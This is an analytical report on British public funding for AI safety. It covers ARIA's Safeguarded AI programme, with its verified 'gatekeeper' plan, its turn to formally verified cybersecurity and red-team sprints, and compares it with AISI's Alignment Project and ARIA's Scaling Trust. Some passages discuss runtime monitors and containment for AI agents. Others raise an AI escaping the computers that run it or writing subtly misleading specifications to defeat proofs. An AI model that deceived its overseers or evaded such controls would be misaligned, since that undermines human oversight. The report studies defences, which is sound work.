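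*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* warns that work on this scale still needs a great deal of computing power and access to the best models. The projects proved things about ordinary programs, but Dalrymple's plan requires proofs about systems in which a large neural network makes the decisions. Nobody wrote that network's rules down in a form that people can read.

### Could a checker ever approve every safe system?

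Other limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something harmful if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker would need a proof of the conjecture before approving it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a general theorem of this kind about gatekeepers for AI agents.

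NIST (2026) has announced a related proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The agency says its result supports a security model in which developers keep monitoring AI systems and updating their defences, rather than relying on one check before release.

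Neither result rules out the gatekeeper, because it does not have to approve every safe system. It can reject anything without a valid certificate, including some harmless systems, as the checker did in the example with cautious assumptions. Designers can also choose systems that are easy to verify. Dalrymple's plan already includes monitoring and a backup controller, which fits NIST's advice.

It is unclear how much useful work the gatekeeper would block in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights one study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. A verifier stopped most of the unsafe actions, but the agents still had to find an acceptable way to finish their tasks, and they did not reliably do so. Two other sets of tests showed a similar pattern, though the evidence is still thin.

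The review also compared methods against five aims. A method should approve nothing unsafe, approve everything safe, work on large systems, reflect what the rules mean, and leave the agent useful. No method achieved all five. Given the mathematical limits, a gatekeeper may have to reject some things that are safe, but one that doesn't reflect what the rules mean could give false confidence.

### Would AI developers use it?

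Dalrymple argued that some industries cannot buy ordinary AI, anticipating the objection that businesses would simply do that. An electricity company may reject a clever controller because it fails unpredictably, and a guarantee could make such companies willing to buy one. He therefore wanted to demonstrate a system whose full use would be worth billions of pounds.

This gives an electricity company a convincing reason to want a gatekeeper, but it gives the developer of a general chatbot much less reason, since customers already buy its product without a guarantee. Yet the programme also aimed to change how such developers behave. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the original goal as building a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through verifiable gatekeepers.

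Dalrymple used a simple model from game theory to explain how this might happen. The players, who might be companies or countries, decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems until the most dangerous period is over. Their choice depends on how long that period will last and what share of the profits from unrestricted AI they could still earn during it.

| | Years of research needed | Share of unrestricted AI's profits |
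|---|---|---|
| How people saw it in 2024 | 30 | 3% |
| How they might see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% |
| What might then really be possible | 10 | 20% |

In the first row, the players see no benefit in cooperating. If the wait were somewhat shorter, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from cooperating but each would do better by breaking the agreement. Dalrymple thought the last two rows would create a "stag hunt", where each player prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the others to do the same. A demonstration could then change the players' behaviour just by changing what they believed was possible.

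The figures are illustrative assumptions. Even in the most hopeful row, companies would have to give up four-fifths of their potential profits for ten years. In a stag hunt, one player that doubts the others can still end cooperation. Shared certificates would help with part of this problem, because a country could check that a rival's system met an agreed specification. But they could not show whether the rival was also secretly running a second system.

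So far, interest has grown fastest in the less ambitious task of protecting the computers that AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proofs could secure many vulnerable components against AI agents that try to break out, but could not remove every risk. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report on whether formal methods could secure AI infrastructure. Developers have a reason to pay for this work because it protects their own systems and does not require them to hold back a profitable model.

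The review of 38 studies found that runtime monitoring is the only kind of formal safeguard for AI agents themselves that companies already use in real products. It checks each action as it comes up and can usually guarantee only the next step or few steps. It resembles the part of Dalrymple's gatekeeper that watches for surprises, but lacks the world model that was meant to show where a whole plan would lead.

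## How did Safeguarded AI change as frontier AI improved?

Safeguarded AI began as an attempt to put mathematically guaranteed limits on the harm a powerful AI could do. By December 2026 it had become mainly an effort to build software that attackers cannot break into. ARIA cancelled the programme's largest planned award in November 2025, because AI companies were already developing the abilities the award would have funded. ARIA then dropped the second phase of the programme's work on physical systems such as supply chains. Cancelling the award was quick and sensible, and later events have mostly supported the decision, but the programme will now test much less of the original idea.

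### The main changes

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | ARIA was funding nine teams to prepare uses in physical systems, and offered £14.2m for software tools |
| November 2025 | It cancelled the £18m machine-learning award and moved the money to tools |
| Early 2026 | It dropped the second phase of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity |
| Spring 2026 | Nora Ammann replaced David Dalrymple as programme director |
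| May 2026 | Ammann published a new thesis, and ARIA opened a £20m call for cybersecurity projects |
| By October 2026 | ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22m |
| By late November 2026 | ARIA's programme page no longer named a director |

ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59m, which is hard to reconcile with the published figures. These add up to £57.7m, made up of up to £3.5m for the first year of theory, £14.2m for tools, the £18m that ARIA moved and £22m for cybersecurity. That leaves £1.3m for the nine early applications teams and everything else. Yet ARIA is still inviting cybersecurity proposals, at £2.5m to £3.5m per team according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA has probably either raised the budget or spent less than it announced on one part.

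### Who directs the programme now?

Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI for almost three years before becoming its technical adviser. His successor, Ammann, had helped to run the programme since before its launch and already knew the teams and the research, so the change should have caused little disruption. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal part of the ARPA model, in which programmes should outlive their founders.

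Ammann herself seems to have led the programme only briefly. ARIA's programme page listed her as director on 15 October 2026, but no longer listed her on the team by 23 November. The version of 2 December named no director, although it still carried the announcement of her appointment. It listed Agustín Martínez Suñé, a specialist in formal verification and machine learning, as science and technology lead, and Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA does not appear to have announced Ammann's departure or a successor, so it is unclear who directs the programme, which matters because ARIA gives its directors so much personal responsibility.

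### How ARIA cancelled the £18m award

Up to five teams were preparing full proposals for the award, which was to fund the machine learning behind the gatekeeper. Dalrymple describes what happened next in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November.

Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the teams. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could do that, but quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive at the time, who approved the decision.

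Four people at ARIA thus withdrew about 30 per cent of the programme's budget from its planned use, apparently in two conversations. A programme manager at the European Innovation Council could not have done this. The speed also had drawbacks. Dalrymple's account mentions no outside advice, and before the deadline for proposals he was predicting that none would be worth funding. The teams lost their chance of the award after months of preparation.

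### Why ARIA changed course

Dalrymple's main reason was that a dedicated team would now add much less, because he expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed without ARIA's help. He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend.

The forecast has held up well for software. By autumn 2026 Anthropic and Google were using AI to prove properties of widely used programs. It is less clear whether companies will also learn to train neural networks that control physical systems and come with proofs, which was a large part of the award's purpose.

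Dalrymple thought the money would do more good in an open-source toolkit that the next generation of AI systems could use. He also expected AI companies to train their models on it. A proof checker can check whether a model has solved a task, and it is harder to cheat than an ordinary set of tests because a proof must cover every case. Dalrymple called this a "win-win". But better formal reasoning could also make frontier models more capable at tasks unrelated to safety. Anyone will be able to use the toolkit, although he had wanted strict security for the cancelled work.

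Ammann's May 2026 thesis also gives a political reason. It says that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It offers no evidence that agreement has become less likely, and the interview it refers readers to does not discuss the subject. The claim is still plausible, because Dalrymple's original argument depended on companies and countries being willing to wait, and they give up more by waiting when progress is rapid.

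ARIA says it dropped the second phase of physical applications because faster AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. The applications teams were meant to demonstrate a safer way of supplying powerful AI than an open chat service. This demonstration would have mattered most if developers kept high-risk models off the open market, because customers might then have accepted a gatekeeper as the only way to benefit from them.

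"Falsified" is too strong a word, because developers who have released models that ARIA considers high-risk could still decide to withhold more dangerous ones. The argument does explain why ARIA lost interest in this demonstration. A certified supply-chain controller could save money and prevent accidents, but it would not stop anyone from misusing an unrestricted model.

### Tools for large numbers of AI agents

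Ammann's thesis reorganises the programme into two technical areas, Tooling and Applications. Tooling has four parts: mathematical theory, a database for proofs, ways for people to supervise AI's work, and social research on how to agree on acceptable risks and govern the technology.

The database is the biggest change from existing practice. Today's proof software is designed for people to write the proofs, usually as text files. The new system would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects that many AI agents could search and edit at once. For example, one agent might prove that a power grid stays stable as long as no battery supplies more than 50 megawatts, while another raises a battery's limit to 60. Software that merges text might accept both changes if they were in different files. The database is supposed to reject the combination and identify the assumption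 it breaks. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the checker would recheck only what a change affected.

Some systems are too complicated for a person to write a certificate by hand. For these, the thesis proposes training a neural network to act as the certificate, as the function V does in the drifting machine example. Ammann compares the programme's highest ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases.

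The tools for human supervision are meant to help people check specifications, which critics see as the weak point of formal verification. The planned software would look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and show where each part of a specification came from. It would also compare a running system with its world model and warn people when the two differed, a feature kept from the original gatekeeper.

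### Cybersecurity in eight-week sprints

Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, argues that finding and fixing bugs one at a time will not keep up with AI. Better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old systems that cannot easily be switched off. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

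The precedent is HACMS, DARPA's programme of 2012 to 2017 on secure vehicle software. It did not make such software common, because proofs still took a lot of work. According to ARIA's call for proposals, the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, though other accounts give 20. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which ordinary AI models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. The models were given finished specifications, so the benchmark does not test the writing of specifications, which is often the hardest step in a real system.

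When Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall in November 2025, he already knew that Kathleen Fisher, the creator of HACMS, would be ARIA's next chief executive. Her experience should help the programme avoid old mistakes. But ARIA relies on its chief executive to challenge directors, and she may be less sceptical of a plan that builds on HACMS, her best-known success.

The call divides the work between Blue Teams, which build and verify software, and an independent Red Team, which attacks it. A Blue Team would typically have two to four technical staff and up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week sprint. It spends six weeks building a component and proving its key security properties. The Red Team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to attack the component. In the last week the Blue Team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA.

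One of the call's example targets is the software that manages a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. This software decides which devices may join and what each can reach. The team would have to prove that only authorised devices could find or reach protected parts of the network, and that this remained true when someone added a device, changed a key or withdrew permission. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption worked and that whoever issued the devices' identities was trustworthy, so it would not rule out an attacker getting in by tricking the issuer.

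HACMS moved more slowly, with 18-month phases and six weeks for the hackers to attack. Shorter sprints let ARIA choose harder targets as AI improves, which makes sense when a plan can become outdated within a year. But a component that survives one week of attack has passed a weaker test than the HACMS quadcopter did, unless the team keeps it for several sprints. ARIA also planned for the Red Team to test three to five Blue Teams at once. If most of the eight projects are Blue Teams, the Red Team will need more people or have to test each system less thoroughly.

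ARIA set aside £2m to £3m for the Red Team, or 10 to 15 per cent of the call's original budget. IARPA spends about 25 per cent of its whole budget on testing and evaluation. ARIA's arrangement is still a clear improvement on letting teams judge their own work, and no organisation can serve on both the Red Team and a team it tests.

Even perfect software would not prevent every cyberattack. The call covers only attacks that exploit flaws in code, to which it attributes 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. It excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and attacks that exploit the physics of hardware. ARIA puts the value of a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, but this figure describes the size of the problem rather than the likely benefit of eight projects. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical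 barriers, predicts that advanced AI will remove many of them but not all.

To encourage adoption, ARIA lets teams own and sell what they build. If a team takes no steps towards using or selling its system within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to make the work open. Teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check what they have proved.

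### What the teams have produced

The theory teams have been working longest. ARIA planned 10 to 16 awards but made 22, according to its list of projects in June 2026. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven as closed and at least 11 as still active. A closed project could have finished its work or been ended early by the director, so the label is little help in judging how actively ARIA managed these projects.

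Their main joint task is to write a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will describe world models, specifications and proofs. This was still a goal in the May 2026 thesis, which also lists an April 2026 paper on combining proofs about the parts of a system, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects. Combining proofs is useful for large systems because engineers could check a new component without proving everything again, but the paper is still far from a tool that a grid operator could use.

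The platform was still in development in December 2026, when ARIA said it was "building and testing" the toolkit. Galois, the software company that worked on HACMS, is developing a related but more immediate product with two partners, a benchmark called Metron to find out where AI systems fail at reasoning about code. Its funding comes from the wider ARIA opportunity space that included Safeguarded AI, and may not be part of the £59m.

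Nine teams took part in the first phase of physical applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers (University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025)). The best-documented result comes from SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses, and are now working with companies to build and test products. This is sound preparation, but ARIA has not reported that any company uses a certified controller from the project. ARIA let all nine teams finish their first phase and considered extensions for a few.

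The cybersecurity projects are very new. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If they started on 1 September as planned, the first attack tests took place in mid-October. ARIA's page of 2 December gives no results from them.

### Would the proofs have appeared anyway?

On 22 October 2026, about seven weeks after ARIA's projects were due to start, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced security proofs for 123 software libraries. This was the companies' own project. ARIA had issued its call to test whether AI could make such work practical at scale, and the companies had answered much of that question before ARIA's teams could have completed a single sprint.

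Even before the call closed, according to Ammann's letter, the developers of the proof language Lean had used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a very common compression library, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. ARIA therefore cannot take much credit if its teams only show that AI can verify real software.

The companies' proofs leave plenty of harder work undone. One proof from Anthropic shows that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. This rules out a common and dangerous kind of bug, but it does not show that the library does its job correctly. The WireGuard target would require a proof about who can reach what after any sequence of changes to the network. Another of ARIA's examples, a secure login server, involves several processes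 running at once, which makes proofs much harder.

ARIA could also fund work that a company has less reason to pay for, such as repeated attacks by an independent team, specifications that rivals can inspect, and help for operators of power or water systems in installing the result. Whether it does depends on which targets the eight teams choose. A team that repeats Anthropic's work on a different library would add little, and the eight-week sprints give ARIA regular chances to prevent that.

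The toolkit needs a separate test. A Blue Team could succeed simply because it had a good commercial model, so its success would not show that ARIA's tools had helped. The programme could give two groups the same model and the same target, but give only one the toolkit. Metron might supply suitable tasks once it is ready. This comparison would cost little compared with the £18m that ARIA moved into tools.

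### Good management or a retreat?

The cancellation compares well with most of the cases of active management at other agencies. Dalrymple noticed that his assumptions were out of date, said so publicly and gave up the largest award in his programme. ARIA kept its contracts with the existing theory and platform teams, and the new plan added the kind of independent testing that made the HACMS results convincing. Spending the £18m as planned would probably have duplicated much of what AI companies did in the following year.

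The evidence for moving the applications work is weaker. Dalrymple preferred information technology because its results come faster and because people need better ways to oversee AI systems that do long research tasks. Both reasons are fair, but faster progress in AI does not make it less useful to know whether a certified controller can run part of a power grid. It arguably makes the answer more urgent, since companies will want to hand such jobs to AI sooner.

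The pivot also leaves the doubts of some original sceptics unanswered, because ARIA cancelled the area that was supposed to show that AI with safety guarantees could compete with ordinary AI. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* says that Bengio, one of the best-known researchers behind the idea, would concentrate on machine learning and applications. ARIA has since cancelled one of those areas and redirected the other, and its team lists from autumn 2026 do not include him.

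The programme still addresses AI safety. Dalrymple always hoped to strengthen society against dangerous AI, and secure software would make it harder for an AI to steal data, take over machines or escape from the computers that run it. One of the new projects is about containing AI agents. But secure software cannot stop an AI from misleading its users or giving dangerous advice through a channel it is allowed to use. The gatekeeper was meant to limit many kinds of harm, at least those that engineers could describe.

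The new plan also depends more on other people's safety research. Ammann concedes in the thesis that how much useful work AI can do will depend on how reliable and well aligned it is. For example, an AI that wrote subtly misleading specifications could defeat the purpose of a sound proof. The programme is still deciding whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

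Safeguarded AI may still return to physical systems. The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and raises the possibility of another funding call in 2027. But the programme is due to end that December, so teams chosen through such a call would have only months to build what Dalrymple's original plan treated as a central goal.

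## How does director-led funding compare with other public funding of AI safety research?

Britain pays for AI safety research in two different ways. ARIA's programme directors build portfolios around their own plans. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, has run an open competition, the Alignment Project. It is too early to say which produces better research, because much of the work started in 2026 and the portfolios tackle different problems. A director can get many teams to build one shared tool and can change the plan quickly, while AISI's competition backed a wider range of methods and depended less on one person.

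### An open competition for alignment research

Alignment research asks how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By the time it announced the first awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this. ARIA also contributes, so it funds research through both its own director-led programmes and the Alignment Project.

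AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains how it chose among them. Applicants first sent a short outline, which AISI's "research sponsors" judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The 101 applicants who passed this stage then spent a few weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor's help. An independent panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel in case they favoured proposals they had helped to shape.

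Sixty projects won funding, or about one application in 13. The first stage removed about seven in every eight applications, some of which may have been ineligible. The independent panel considered only the rest, and about six in ten of those received money. Much of the selection therefore depended on AISI's own researchers rather than the panel.

The funders could also score applications by their own criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This may have given AI companies a say in which alignment research went ahead, but the guidance does not say how much their scores counted.

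The winners came from eight countries, as Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports, and from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. AISI describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
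- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are using economic theory to study how an AI's behaviour depends on what its designers let it remember.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model will emerge.

The average award was about £450,000. AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, so many are probably still running, and AISI has not reported their findings. It had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 and gives no reason. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

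### Scaling Trust and its Arena

ARIA's second large AI programme, Scaling Trust, has £49.8 million to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with other agents they have no reason to trust. For example, a buyer's agent might need to negotiate with a seller's agent without revealing the most the buyer would pay. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) breaks the problem into four steps: turning a user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiating a shared policy with the other agent, designing a protocol to enforce it, and reporting convincingly on what happened.

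In its FAQ for Scaling Trust applicants, ARIA says the programme is "not an AI safety programme" and directs safety-focused proposals to Safeguarded AI. Safety and security overlap, since an AI agent that leaks data when an attacker prompts it to is both unsafe and insecure. But it would be unfair to judge Scaling Trust by its contribution to alignment.

ARIA says its first group of projects includes seven on tools and two on theory. One team is hiding watermarks in robots' movements to help certify how the robots behave. A theory team is studying models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA had planned for three research centres and four to 12 smaller theory teams, so it has many places left to fill. It is accepting applications continuously but may make no awards in a given quarter.

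The main test of the tools will be in the Arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Rival teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA plans to score each agent on utility as well as security, because an agent that refused all communication would never leak a secret but would be useless. The initial prize pool is £8 million, and winners must open-source their agents to collect their prizes.

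The Arena will be open to competitors worldwide, which makes it harder for funded teams to hide a weak tool. The Arena is less independent of ARIA itself, which will choose the challenges and plans to enter its own baseline agent and attackers. Similarly, IARPA paid for the tests in its TrojAI programme. ARIA plans a safety committee that can give independent opinions on the Arena's rules and challenges.

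There are no results yet. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in October 2026, but the programme's main page, *Scaling Trust*, now says early 2027. The delay could weaken ARIA's planned mid-2027 review of which tool-building teams deserve more money, because ARIA may have only a few months of scores by then.

ARIA says it will treat the theory teams differently, avoiding short-term metrics and agreeing milestones with each team separately. This approach is closer to the freedom given to the Howard Hughes biologists than to a strict ARPA programme. It suggests that even an agency built around active management doubts that the same methods suit every kind of research.

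### Small grants for speculative ideas

ARIA's seed grants initially provide up to £500,000 each for work outside its main programmes. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists 15 AI seeds in Nora Ammann's portfolio, one of them complete. They explore different mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI.

Some of Ammann's seeds, such as Galois's benchmark for formal verification, are close to Safeguarded AI. Others take quite different approaches. Vanessa Kosoy is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, the research group Timaeus is studying how the geometry of training shapes a model, and the forecasting company Metaculus is working on automated estimates of risk. One director can therefore fund many independent projects. But the seeds are nearly all mathematical, whereas the Alignment Project also reached economists and cognitive scientists.

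### The methods side by side

"Unknown" in this table means that no public figure or rule seems to be available.

| | Safeguarded AI | Scaling Trust | Ammann's AI seeds | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £59m | £49.8m | Total unknown | £27m |
| Who chooses | Director, with the chief executive's approval | Director, with the chief executive's approval | Director, under separate ARIA rules | AISI researchers, then an independent panel and a board |
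| Planned time from call to decision | Unknown; about four months from call to start for cybersecurity | 11 weeks | Unknown | 14 to 16 weeks |
| Projects | At least 39 | 9 at first | 15 | 60 |
| Range of methods | Mostly formal verification | Mostly cryptography, security and agent tools | Mostly mathematical | Many disciplines |
| Power to stop a project | Director | Director, after discussion with the team | Unknown | Funders, after a formal review |
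| Number stopped early | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent testing | Red Team for cybersecurity | Arena, from early 2027 | Unknown | None announced |
| Publication | Cybersecurity teams must publish specifications and proofs | Software open-source by default | Unknown | Decided case by case |
| Dependence on one person | High | High | High | Lower |

The number of projects a programme funds is a poor measure of how many approaches it supports. Safeguarded AI has made at least 39 awards, but most of them depend on formal verification being useful. If it isn't, nearly all of them could fail. The Alignment Project's 60 awards are less likely to all fail for a single reason.

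ARIA's process looks somewhat faster. ARIA planned to tell Scaling Trust applicants its decision a little over five weeks after the deadline, compared with eight to ten weeks for the Alignment Project. But AISI's timetable included weeks for sponsors to help applicants, and that help could have improved the research. Both figures are also planned times. AISI meant to decide by 19 November 2025, and the Canadian institute Amii (2026) announced its researchers' awards on 19 February 2026, though applicants may have heard much earlier.

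Open competitions can also be quick. AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, aims to decide within eight to ten weeks of an application (AISI's *Grants*). The institute has also made 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI risks. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, helped run the peer review for that scheme (UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*).

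The Alignment Project also has more control over its teams than a traditional grant-maker. It pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and sponsors typically hold monthly calls with the researchers. If a team cannot finish, the funders can end the grant or ask for some of the money back. ARIA's approach sounds gentler, since the agency promises Scaling Trust's teams that any decision to close a project will be shared and will not come as a surprise.

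The larger difference is who can change the whole plan. Safeguarded AI's director dropped an £18 million award after talking to three colleagues. The Alignment Project has 16 funders and 60 separate grants, with no single plan that one person can revise. This arrangement makes it harder for the project to react when AI advances, but it also prevents one person's mistaken forecast from redirecting all the money.

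Relying on one person also creates problems when that person leaves. ARIA now describes Ammann as Safeguarded AI's former director, and 14 of the seeds in her portfolio are still running. Her successor may value them less than she did. At AISI, a sponsor's departure would affect only the projects they were following.

### Do directors fund people they already know?

AI safety is a small field, so a director will know many of the applicants. Joar Skalse, who leads one of the seeds, co-wrote the paper that set out Safeguarded AI's framework. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page lists Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge under the short projects that helped to shape the programme, and he then won a place in the main programme. Both researchers have relevant expertise, so neither award is evidence of favouritism. But a paid early project gives a team time to learn what the director wants, and outsiders with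 equally good ideas don't get that chance.

The usual reply is that expertise requires such ties. Someone who had never worked with the leading researchers would struggle to judge their proposals or persuade them to cooperate. A director who has watched a team work for three months also knows things about it that a written application would not reveal.

ARIA has some safeguards against conflicts of interest. Under the rules in ARIA (2024), directors cannot see or decide on a proposal if they have a real or perceived conflict, and another director takes over. At least three other experts must review each full proposal, two of them from outside the agency, although none can approve or reject it. The rules do not specify whether past collaboration counts as a conflict. If ARIA counted it as one, a director might have to leave decisions about much of the field to a colleague who knows less about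 it.

These ties can also exist under open competition. Bengio is one of the expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus (AISI), and LawZero was among the winners. AISI says it considered conflicts of interest throughout, and the advisers' published role does not include choosing projects. But an open call to researchers in 42 countries is more likely to bring in people the funder has never met.

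Both organisations could check how serious the problem is by publishing the share of applicants, and the share of winners, who had previously worked with someone involved in the decision. A much higher share among winners would give an outside evaluator reason to look more closely, though it would not prove bias, because well-connected researchers may also write better proposals.

### Which problems suit a director?

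A director has the clearest advantage when separate teams must produce something that works together. Safeguarded AI's theorists, for example, need to agree on common languages. If each had an independent grant, they might produce good papers but several incompatible languages. The same is true of Scaling Trust, whose negotiation tools must pass their results to its protocol designers.

A measurable target also helps the director decide where to move money. If attackers keep breaking into one agent but fail against another, the director has a good reason to shift funding to the second. Secure software and agent security both suit this approach fairly well, although a target can still fail to reflect what users want, as in IARPA's forecasting tournament.

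It is much harder to set a target for making an AI that never wants to cause harm. Researchers disagree about whether the solution will come from training methods, economics, the study of human minds or something else. A director could not rank Bergemann's work on memory against LawZero's work on checking hypotheses with a common score, and would have to choose mainly by personal conviction.

How widely a funder should spread its money depends partly on how much each approach needs. Suppose a funder has £9 million and one of ten approaches will work, but nobody knows which. If £900,000 is enough to show whether an approach works, the funder can find the right one by funding all ten, while a director who gives three approaches £3 million each has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. But if each approach needs £3 million, a funder who splits the money evenly will find nothing. A director with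 good judgement about which three to choose would have better odds. The case for director-led funding of alignment research depends heavily on whether anyone has such judgement yet.

The Alignment Project's shortlist could be used to test, at little expense, how differently a director would choose. An ARIA director could read the 101 shortlisted proposals, without knowing the results, and pick 60. Two random selections of 60 would share about 36 proposals on average. If the director and the board agreed on 55, the choice of method would matter little at that stage. If they agreed on only 40, the projects they disagreed on would be worth following, including the rejected ones that got funding elsewhere.
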